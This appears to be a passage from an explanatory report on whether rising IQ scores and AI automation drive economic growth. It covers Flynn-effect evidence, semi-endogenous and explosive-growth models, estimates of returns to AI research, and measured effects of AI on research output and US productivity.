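**The gains were narrow.** The failures of measurement invariance make it unlikely that workers gained anything like 15 points of general ability in fifty years. The Swedish skill prices imply a contribution to growth of only about 0.12 percentage points a year. Narrow gains may still have mattered by preparing more people to study science, an effect that wages do not isolate. In *Measuring Two Different Things* (Cato Unbound, 2007), Flynn suggests that people who classify the world only by practical use are not equipped even for elementary algebra. If so, the gains made it possible for many more people to become scientists, and part of their effect is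 counted as the effect of having more researchers.

**The gains were at the bottom.** More ability among low scorers would raise output without producing more inventors. The economist Bryan Caplan leans toward this view in the 2017 Econlib post that drew the reader's comment about Flynn. He argues that Plato, Hume and Gauss seem as clever as any thinker of the twentieth century, even though the modern world has far more people and educates women. Perhaps history's great minds came from well-fed families, and everybody else has since caught up. Caplan admits that his comparison rests on his own impression of the thinkers. Several readers replied that earlier thinkers had easier discoveries left to make, which would make them look cleverer.

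In the countries that matter most here, the test data are evidence against the idea that IQ gains came mostly among lower scorers. Caplan quotes Flynn's survey of seven countries with scores for the whole distribution. Denmark, Spain and Norway had gained mostly in the lower half, but France, the Netherlands and the United States had gained about equally at every level. (Flynn treated Britain, the seventh, as a special case.) The Netherlands matters because Flynn had looked for the renaissance there, and the United States matters because it is the frontier economy.

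Rising IQ scores would have increased the share of very high scorers even if people at the top gained less than average. A gain of 15 points at every level raises the share of people above 145 about 17-fold. If people at the top gained only half as much, that share would still rise between four- and fivefold. The number of very high scorers would have stayed the same only if people at the top gained almost nothing.

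**Rising scores may have added a steady amount to growth.** *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, a 2024 paper on the latest version of the standard adult test, describes the American gain of 3 points a decade as constant for about a century. Without that gain, American growth might have been 1.7 percent instead of 2.0. This explanation doesn't require a coincidence, but we can't confirm it from American growth alone. Schooling produced some of the score gains, so the 0.3 percentage points overlap with the half point that Charles Jones credits to rising education, and we can't add the two.

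**Ideas got harder to find**, which may have cancelled out the gains from abler researchers. If each IQ point makes researchers 1 percent more effective, they became about 0.3 percent more effective each year, while US research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year. Greater ability would have offset only about a seventeenth of that decline. The growing difficulty of finding ideas therefore explains why abler researchers would not have made growth accelerate, but it could reconcile the 1.65-point prediction with actual growth only by an exact coincidence.

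A combination of several of these explanations fits the evidence best. The gains in ability were real but narrower than the scores suggest, they added a few tenths of a percentage point to growth at a fairly steady rate, and prosperity caused some of the gains. The explanation based on gains among the lowest scorers has the weakest support, at least for the United States.

### Whether falling scores offer a test

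If rising IQ scores contribute steadily to growth, their effect should become visible when scores stop rising. In 2014, Meisenberg thought scores were levelling off in the most advanced countries because people were reaching biological limits. He predicted that those economies would stagnate while poorer ones, whose scores were still rising, kept growing, and that the correlation between intelligence and growth would then turn negative.

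Scores have even fallen in several countries. Teasdale and Owen (2005) found that Danish scores peaked in the late 1990s and then fell below their 1991 level within a few years. A synthesis described in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* found reversals in 13 countries across four continents, in studies dating from as early as 1920.

The recent declines in scores are hard to use as evidence because the average score of the workforce changes much later than the scores of young people. Norwegian conscripts' scores peaked in about 1993. Suppose they had been rising by 0.3 points a year and then began to fall by 0.2 points a year. For many years, young people starting work would still have scored higher than the people retiring, who had entered the workforce in the 1950s and 1960s. The average worker's score would have kept rising, ever more slowly, until about 2020, so most of the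 published growth record would come from years before it began to fall.

Growth in Norway slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, but it also slowed in most other rich countries, including Austria, where test scores rose on every subtest between 2005 and 2018. Oil affects Norway's income more than a few points of IQ could, and a small country can keep using ideas from abroad whatever happens to its own researchers.

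The reason scores fell also matters. Teasdale and Owen suggest that scores in Denmark fell partly because fewer teenagers entered three-year academic programmes. If those teenagers learned a trade instead, they may have scored lower on the army's test but gained skills that employers wanted. The comparison of brothers in the Norwegian study shows that something in the environment changed, which leaves open the same possibility in Norway.

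On the assumptions above, the full decline reaches the Norwegian workforce only in about 2038, when every worker will have started work after the peak. The wage-based estimate predicts that growth will then be about half a percentage point lower than when scores were rising, which is too small a difference to separate from everything else that affects an economy. The 6 percent estimate predicts a fall of 3 percentage points, which would more than wipe out normal growth and be obvious.

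## Economic models of explosive growth from AI

Rising IQ scores made workers more able, but the number of workers and researchers still depended on how many children people had. Models of explosive growth start from the idea that if computers and robots can do whatever workers do, an economy can add labour by spending its output on more machines.

### Labour that output can buy

In Solow's model, if technology and the number of workers stay the same, doubling the machines raises output by only 26 percent, because capital's exponent, α, is about a third. Output per machine keeps falling as machines accumulate. Eventually all saving goes into replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops.

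Now suppose that an AI system, with a robot body where the job needs one, does the work of one person. With H people and M such systems, Solow's equation becomes:

Y = K^α × (A × (H + M))^(1−α)

K is the stock of other machines and A the level of technology. Once M is much larger than H, the number of people hardly matters. People can buy both K and M with output, and doubling both doubles output. Output per unit of machinery, here called B, therefore stops falling, and the economy grows at a constant rate:

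growth = s × B − δ

Here s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of machinery that wears out each year. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an investment share of 20 percent, wear of 5 percent and capital worth 2.5 years of output, which makes B 0.4. Growth is then 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. It continues without any population growth or new ideas, which is impossible in Solow's model.

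Growth of 3 percent is not explosive. For growth to reach 30 percent at the same investment share, B would have to rise to 1.75, meaning that machinery would produce 1.75 times its own value every year. That would take about 74 years if better technology raised B by 2 percent a year.

The wait is shorter if AI systems also do research. In the semi-endogenous model, the long-run growth rate of technology is proportional to the growth rate of research effort. Human research effort cannot outgrow the population forever, but AI research effort can grow as fast as output does. Faster output growth then speeds up the growth of research, which raises B more quickly and speeds up output again. In the equations, output becomes infinite at a finite date. In practice, a limit the equations leave out, such as the supply of energy, would stop it first.

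A similar loop may explain why growth sped up in the past, when new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Davidson puts world growth at below 0.1 percent a year in the distant past, about 1 percent around 1800 and 3 percent in recent decades. He guesses that research effort rose about 1,000-fold over 2,000 years. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. In a 2021 report, Davidson proposes that AI systems could restore it by taking the place of people. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he saw a better than 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2100.

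Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had reached a similar result in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks that are hard to automate may hold it back. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and also treated explosive growth as possible. Wim Naudé applied the same 30 percent threshold and concluded that explosive growth is not imminent.

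### Automating only research

Much of the public argument concerns AI that does research while people still make most goods. The population limit then partly returns. Output grows at the rate of technology (g) plus population (n), and research effort grows with the output that pays for it. With ideas getting harder to find at the rate Charles Jones estimates for the US economy (β = 3) and no duplicated work (λ = 1):

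g = (g + n) / 3, so g = n / 2

When a fixed share of the population does the research, the long-run growth rate of technology is one third of the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, automating research raises long-run technology growth from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. If the population is constant, technology growth gradually falls to zero even with automated research.

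Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion in a review of this literature. Fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, sharply raises growth in nearly every version of the models. Automating research speeds up this increase but may not cause it on its own.

The calculation assumes, however, that a dollar always buys the same amount of AI research. If AI research makes AI cheaper or better, a dollar buys more research each year, and research effort can grow faster than output. Whether this feedback loop is strong enough to cause explosive growth depends on AI research in particular.

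### How fast AI labour is growing

MacAskill and Moorhouse's 500-fold figure compares the growth rates of AI and human cognitive labour. If human cognitive labour grows by 5 percent a year, AI labour grows by 2,500 percent, which multiplies it by 26 every year. With continuously compounded rates, another common measure, the same figures make AI labour grow only about 67 times as fast.

The claim rests on several trends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training run add another factor of three. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing training compute more than 30-fold a year. The inputs are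 uncertain. The 90 percent interval for growth in training compute alone from 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

Converting this into labour is harder, because more training compute produces a better system and nobody knows how many ordinary workers a better system is worth. But the argument does not need an exact conversion. Suppose AI now does 0.1 percent as much cognitive work as people do, and that its work grows 26-fold a year. It would do about 2.6 percent as much as people after one year, 68 percent after two, and 18 times as much after three. If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of ten, these dates move by less than a year.

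A century of progress in a decade would require technology to grow by 20 percent a year instead of 2, and ideas would get harder to find ten times as fast. In the semi-endogenous equation, with β at 3 and no duplication of research, research effort would have to rise about 4,000-fold over the decade. The ten-million-fold rise in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario far exceeds this. If duplication is common enough that λ is 0.5, the required rise is 16 million-fold, and their scenario falls slightly short.

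This calculation treats thought as the only input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect uneven progress, with large gains in mathematics and computer science and smaller ones in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

### Weak links

Models with bottlenecks start from the observation that most products need several kinds of work. Suppose that building houses takes design and construction, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Output is then:

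output = 2 / (1/design + 1/construction)

Suppose output equals 2/(1/design + 1/construction). If design and construction are both 100, output is 100. If AI makes design unlimited, 1/design falls to zero, but output only doubles to 200 as long as construction stays at 100. If the designers then become builders and construction doubles to 200, output reaches 400. Whether freed workers can move to the remaining tasks therefore matters as much as the automation.

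Jones and Tonetti derive a general formula for the case in which nobody moves. If AI performs, at no cost and without limit, tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, output rises to this multiple of its old level:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They apply the formula to software, which is about 2 percent of US GDP, and to all cognitive labour, which they take to be a third:

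| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, both gains would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, at which free cognitive labour adds less than a fifth to GDP. If all the resources it frees could move into other tasks, the GDP gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 125 percent instead of 50 percent. These are one-time increases in the level of GDP, and they exclude the effect of any new ideas the AI systems might produce.

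The history of computing is evidence for a low elasticity of substitution. If computers could easily replace other inputs, people would have spent a growing share of income on them as they became cheaper. Information technology still accounts for less than 5 percent of value added, according to slides by Jones. But past computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, so their history is weaker evidence about machines that can learn most jobs.

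### How slowly weak links give way

Long-run growth depends mainly on whether any essential task stays with people. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines never take over 5 percent of tasks. At their preferred elasticity, infinite output on the other 95 percent would make the economy about 3.6 times as rich. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. If machines eventually do every task, output depends only on machinery, as in the equation with B, and growth explodes.

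To estimate how quickly this might happen, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several sectors and to estimate when machines had taken over each one, a step they call "heroic measurement". They conclude that in American private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses automated only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

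They then simulated two futures in which automation raises output, output pays for research, and research leads to more automation. If AI continues the past pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks must always stay with people. In May 2026, Jones presented updated simulations in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fast case and changes by about a tenth of a percentage point in the slow case.

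Neither simulation is a dated forecast. The fast one has the economy growing at 4.2 percent from the start, in 2020, which did not happen. The slow one is less reassuring than it looks. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the whole feedback loop in a number Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Otherwise long-run growth is:

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

In the slow case, Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, so growth eventually reaches 19 percent, though extremely slowly. With a Φ of 0.90, growth would reach 9 percent, and with a Φ of 1.05 it would have no limit. A measure of past automation that depends on a chatbot's estimates cannot distinguish between these values.

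Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a post on a personal blog, accepts Jones and Tonetti's model and disputes only the dates. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work by about 2030, while their slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor argues that once people are no longer the weak link, the elasticity stops mattering much, and growth should reach at least 30 percent by 2040. The weakest step in this argument is assuming that the rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks will carry over to physical work.

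### Whether AI research can sustain itself

AI research is a good test case for the feedback loop because its product, better AI, can do more AI research. If AI systems do all the research, a software improvement that doubles their efficiency doubles the number of researchers a company can run on the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of self-reinforcing acceleration a software-driven intelligence explosion. The term refers to an explosion in the quality of AI, not to explosive economic growth.

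The central parameter is the return to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of research doubles the workforce, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, so each doubling takes less time. If r is below 1, progress slows.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

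Other estimates are lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own figure with estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The last column follows from r if researchers do not duplicate one another's work:

| Field and source | Estimate of r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the one before |
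|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 13% longer |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 5% shorter |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 13% shorter |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 16% shorter |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 46% shorter |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. These estimates generally come from dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs, both of which are hard to observe. Companies do not publish how many of their staff do research, and much of the progress came while they were also using far more computing power every year.

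### Whether thought can replace computing power

The return to research effort does not account for the need to run experiments. A million AI researchers might have a million ideas but only enough chips to test a few of them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing power in AI research. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, better ideas and more careful experimental design can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits progress. In that case, an explosion would require each advance in AI to speed up the next even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

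They inferred the elasticity from how much computing power AI companies bought per employee. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that can easily replace employees with computing power buys much more of it per employee. Their data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024.

Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over that decade, and companies bought far more of it per employee. On their own, these changes imply an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between computing power and thought, which means that one can easily replace the other. But AI models also grew, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the newest model. If so, such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative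 values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate for OpenAI in the same year is that about 90 percent of the computing power used for research and development went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would matter little, but if it changed over time, both elasticity estimates could be wrong. Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from much smaller experiments, and better methods might let them predict more.

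### Better AI and cheaper AI

Standard models also treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Both must improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

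Research output can still grow a lot before the tasks that need humans limit it. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of research tasks with unlimited efficiency, and the human researchers all move to the remaining tenth. At Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, research output can reach about 370 times what the researchers could produce without AI. At an elasticity near zero, it can reach only ten times that level.

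Tadepalli estimates that efficiency, measured as the research a unit of computing power can do on a fixed set of tasks, grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon from the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He used the human completion times of 96 tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. He counts only the 46 percent of the time horizon's growth that he attributes to better software, because the explosion in question has to happen without more chips. On these estimates, capability improves about three and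 a half times as fast as the explosion requires.

Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of runs. He stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the slower of the two in 80 percent of runs. Published estimates also disagree more about efficiency than about any other input, by a factor of ten. His model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training, so it does not address the problem that Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

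### The loop as it stands now

Tadepalli asks where current trends lead, and the estimates of r apply once AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether 2026 AI systems already improve research enough to sustain an acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on an index that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. To sustain an acceleration, those points must provide enough extra research for the next doubling. If algorithmic efficiency grows about as fast as research effort, as they assume, research effort must also double, so each point must increase it by at least 15 percent. The best available figure is about 9 percent, based on a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, spread over the 16 points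 that Anthropic's models gained in the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

The threshold is as uncertain as the measurement, because Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, while the estimates they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent. If the 9 percent figure were right, the loop would then already be sustaining itself.

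An acceleration could also be brief. AI may improve some parts of AI development much more than others, and some parts have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, research can at most double its speed. Progress then slows until AI also improves the parts that lagged.

### From faster AI progress to faster growth

Even a lasting acceleration in AI research would not necessarily speed up the economy. The ratio r, which is λ divided by β, is estimated at 1 or more for much of AI research but about a third for the US economy as a whole, using Charles Jones's estimate of 3 for β. Software may therefore improve ever faster while the average industry does not.

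Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop within AI research needs only the narrow kind. Code optimisations are easy to check automatically, so AI could become superhuman at making them while it still lacks data for messier jobs. Chan and colleagues add that even AI that is superhuman at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time.

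Better AI also raises economic output or an AI company's revenue, which pays for more chips to develop better AI. This loop can operate within one company long before it shows up in GDP. It could also relieve a shortage of chips for experiments, but building chip factories and power stations takes years.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops together. Advances in one field, such as software, make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every field. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough.

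All of these models depend on an assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Philip Trammell doubts that Bloom and colleagues' evidence is enough to establish this. When a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that is easier to improve. Research on each existing product could then become steadily less productive even if research in general did not. Trammell worries that researchers who forecast the effects of AI, himself included, have relied too heavily on the semi-endogenous model. If they have, the β of 3 that keeps automated research alone from causing explosive growth is also uncertain.

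## Measured effects of AI on research and output

Growth models assume values for how much AI raises people's output, how much research AI can do alone, and how quickly these gains reach the wider economy. Researchers have begun to measure all three, but their measurements are much better for single tasks than for whole economies.

### Trials at work

In an early study, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. During chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. Because some agents got it months before others, the economists could compare those who had it with similar agents who were still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 percent on average. New and less skilled agents gained about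 twice as much, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

The assistant had learned from past chats which replies worked, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it spread the best agents' methods to the other agents. That is closer to the adoption of known techniques that Nelson and Phelps described than to invention, and it would give a company a one-time gain in productivity.

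AI at first slowed experienced programmers down. In early 2025, METR (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on software they knew well and randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. This is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up, including the one behind the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff.

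When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, the result changed direction. Developers from the original group took about 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4 percent less. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, but both probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and either stayed out of the trial or held back the tasks where they expected it to help most.

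METR has since tried a design that gives everyone AI and varies the model. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large gain, but the pilot tested only one task, which had an easily measured goal. Because everyone used AI, the pilot also does not show how either group would have done without it.

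AI performs less impressively on work that is harder to score. METR's *Notes* (2026) report that, in one check of AI-written code that had passed automatic tests, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six of the latest models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

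### Research inside AI companies

AI companies use their own systems more heavily than anyone else, so effects on research should appear there first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete a task unaided when a researcher gives them one. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage when a finished model serves users.

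If researchers did only tasks like these, and checking the agents' work took no time, handing over 46 percent of the tasks would make research 1/(1 − 0.46), or 1.85, times as fast. At the March rate, it would have been 1.3 times as fast. Real gains are probably smaller, because someone has to find the failures and redo the work. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. If they pick tasks that suit the agents, 46 percent overstates the share of all research that agents can do. If they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the doubling since March understates how much the agents have improved.

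OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own computing power, but such heavy use suggests that researchers find the agents worth using. These figures measure an input to research, though, and give little indication of how many more discoveries result.

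The same difficulty affects Anthropic's figure that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. When code takes less effort to write, people write programs that were not worth the effort before, so the value of the code rises less than eightfold. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher achieves.

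Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes its staff's review of internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the staff found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even those who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

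### A sudden improvement in prediction

If AI speeds up AI research, new models should improve faster. One measure of this improvement is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

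*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's figures for this measure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The usual relation between computing power and loss predicts a gradual slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing power lowers loss by less than the last.

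AI agents did not necessarily cause the break, although it came as they were taking over more research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests an explanation that doesn't involve AI agents. OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. It then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. OpenAI's president had indeed described the model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research.

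The faster rate after the break would then be temporary catch-up, like the growth of a country adopting a backlog of foreign techniques, and it should slow once the backlog is used up. If AI research caused the break instead, the fast rate should continue, and rival companies with equally good agents should show a similar speedup.

Loss also covers only part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Another problem is that OpenAI's test text is code. If a company trained its newer models on more code, loss on this sample would fall faster than loss on text in general.

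### Ideas at the frontier

In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that AI models had memorised most known facts but, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery. Cunningham and Rush (2026) quote him in *How much has discovery accelerated?* to show how quickly this changed.

One of the 2026 discoveries concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is on the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. The conjecture is about rules, built from polynomials, that move every point in a space to another point. If a certain determinant of a rule's derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere, the rule can be undone near any given point. According to the conjecture, another polynomial rule then undoes it everywhere. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. Although such an example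 is hard to find, a reader can check it easily by calculating the determinant and confirming that the rule sends two different points to the same place.

Some of this work seems to need little guidance from experts. Cunningham and Rush quote Anthropic's account of how a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model. They caution that experts can still contribute by choosing the problems, training the model and checking its answers.

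These results establish that AI can produce ideas at the frontier, at least in mathematics. For growth, the number of such ideas and their economic value matter more than the difficulty of the best one. Cunningham and Rush therefore looked for changes in the overall pace of discovery, whoever made the discoveries:

| Public record | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a file-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
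| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Combinatorics papers on arXiv | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | up about 50 rating points a year since 2013 | no acceleration |

Reports of security flaws sped up sharply, and progress in mathematics probably did too. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from five well-known lists of open questions. But Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in the seven records of algorithmic efficiency they examined. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had made five credited contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the total progress.

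That is surprising, because the feedback loop in AI research depends on algorithmic efficiency. Secrecy may explain part of it. Companies have good reason to keep better training methods private, whereas people who find flaws in public software usually report them. People have also spent heavily on using AI to look for security flaws, and that work may suit AI better.

Benchmark results are similarly uneven. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures sped up when companies began training models to reason at length, with the gains mainly in programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which uses machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools.

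### More papers than anyone can check

AI has increased the number of papers. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post work before journals review it, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the cap a stopgap and said that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October. Few researchers post more than two papers a month, so the cap does little to stop a rise that comes from many people each writing slightly more.

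There is little sign that the papers themselves got better. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that arXiv papers contained no more theorems, tables or figures than before, and that errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer since 2022. Output per author had risen, but mostly because more authors shared each paper. The analysis dates from June and covers open academic work, where researchers get the best AI systems late.

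The server's difficulty is an example of a weak link. If AI doubles the number of papers while moderators and referees can read only as many as before, either more papers go unchecked or good ones wait longer. The problem is smaller where checking is easy. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a programmer can confirm a security flaw by exploiting it. But even in security, the number of flaws that attackers used rose by only 10 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of reported flaws rose by 45 percent. Attacks can come months or years after a report, so part of that gap may close.

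### The productivity statistics

The United States is the natural place to look for a wider effect because it leads in both AI and productivity. US output per hour grew by 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth was faster in the final quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6 percent according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), which implies that the other three quarters averaged about 1.6 percent. Manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.3 percent in the final quarter.

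| Period | Growth in US output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to late 2025 | 2.2 |
| Early 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7 |
| 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Productivity growth has therefore picked up since the 2010s, though only to a rate that was ordinary for much of the twentieth century. The timing does not fit well with AI as the cause. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the start of 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when hardly any company could have reorganised its work around AI. Growth in the latest year was slower than the average since 2023, even though AI systems were far better and much more widely used.

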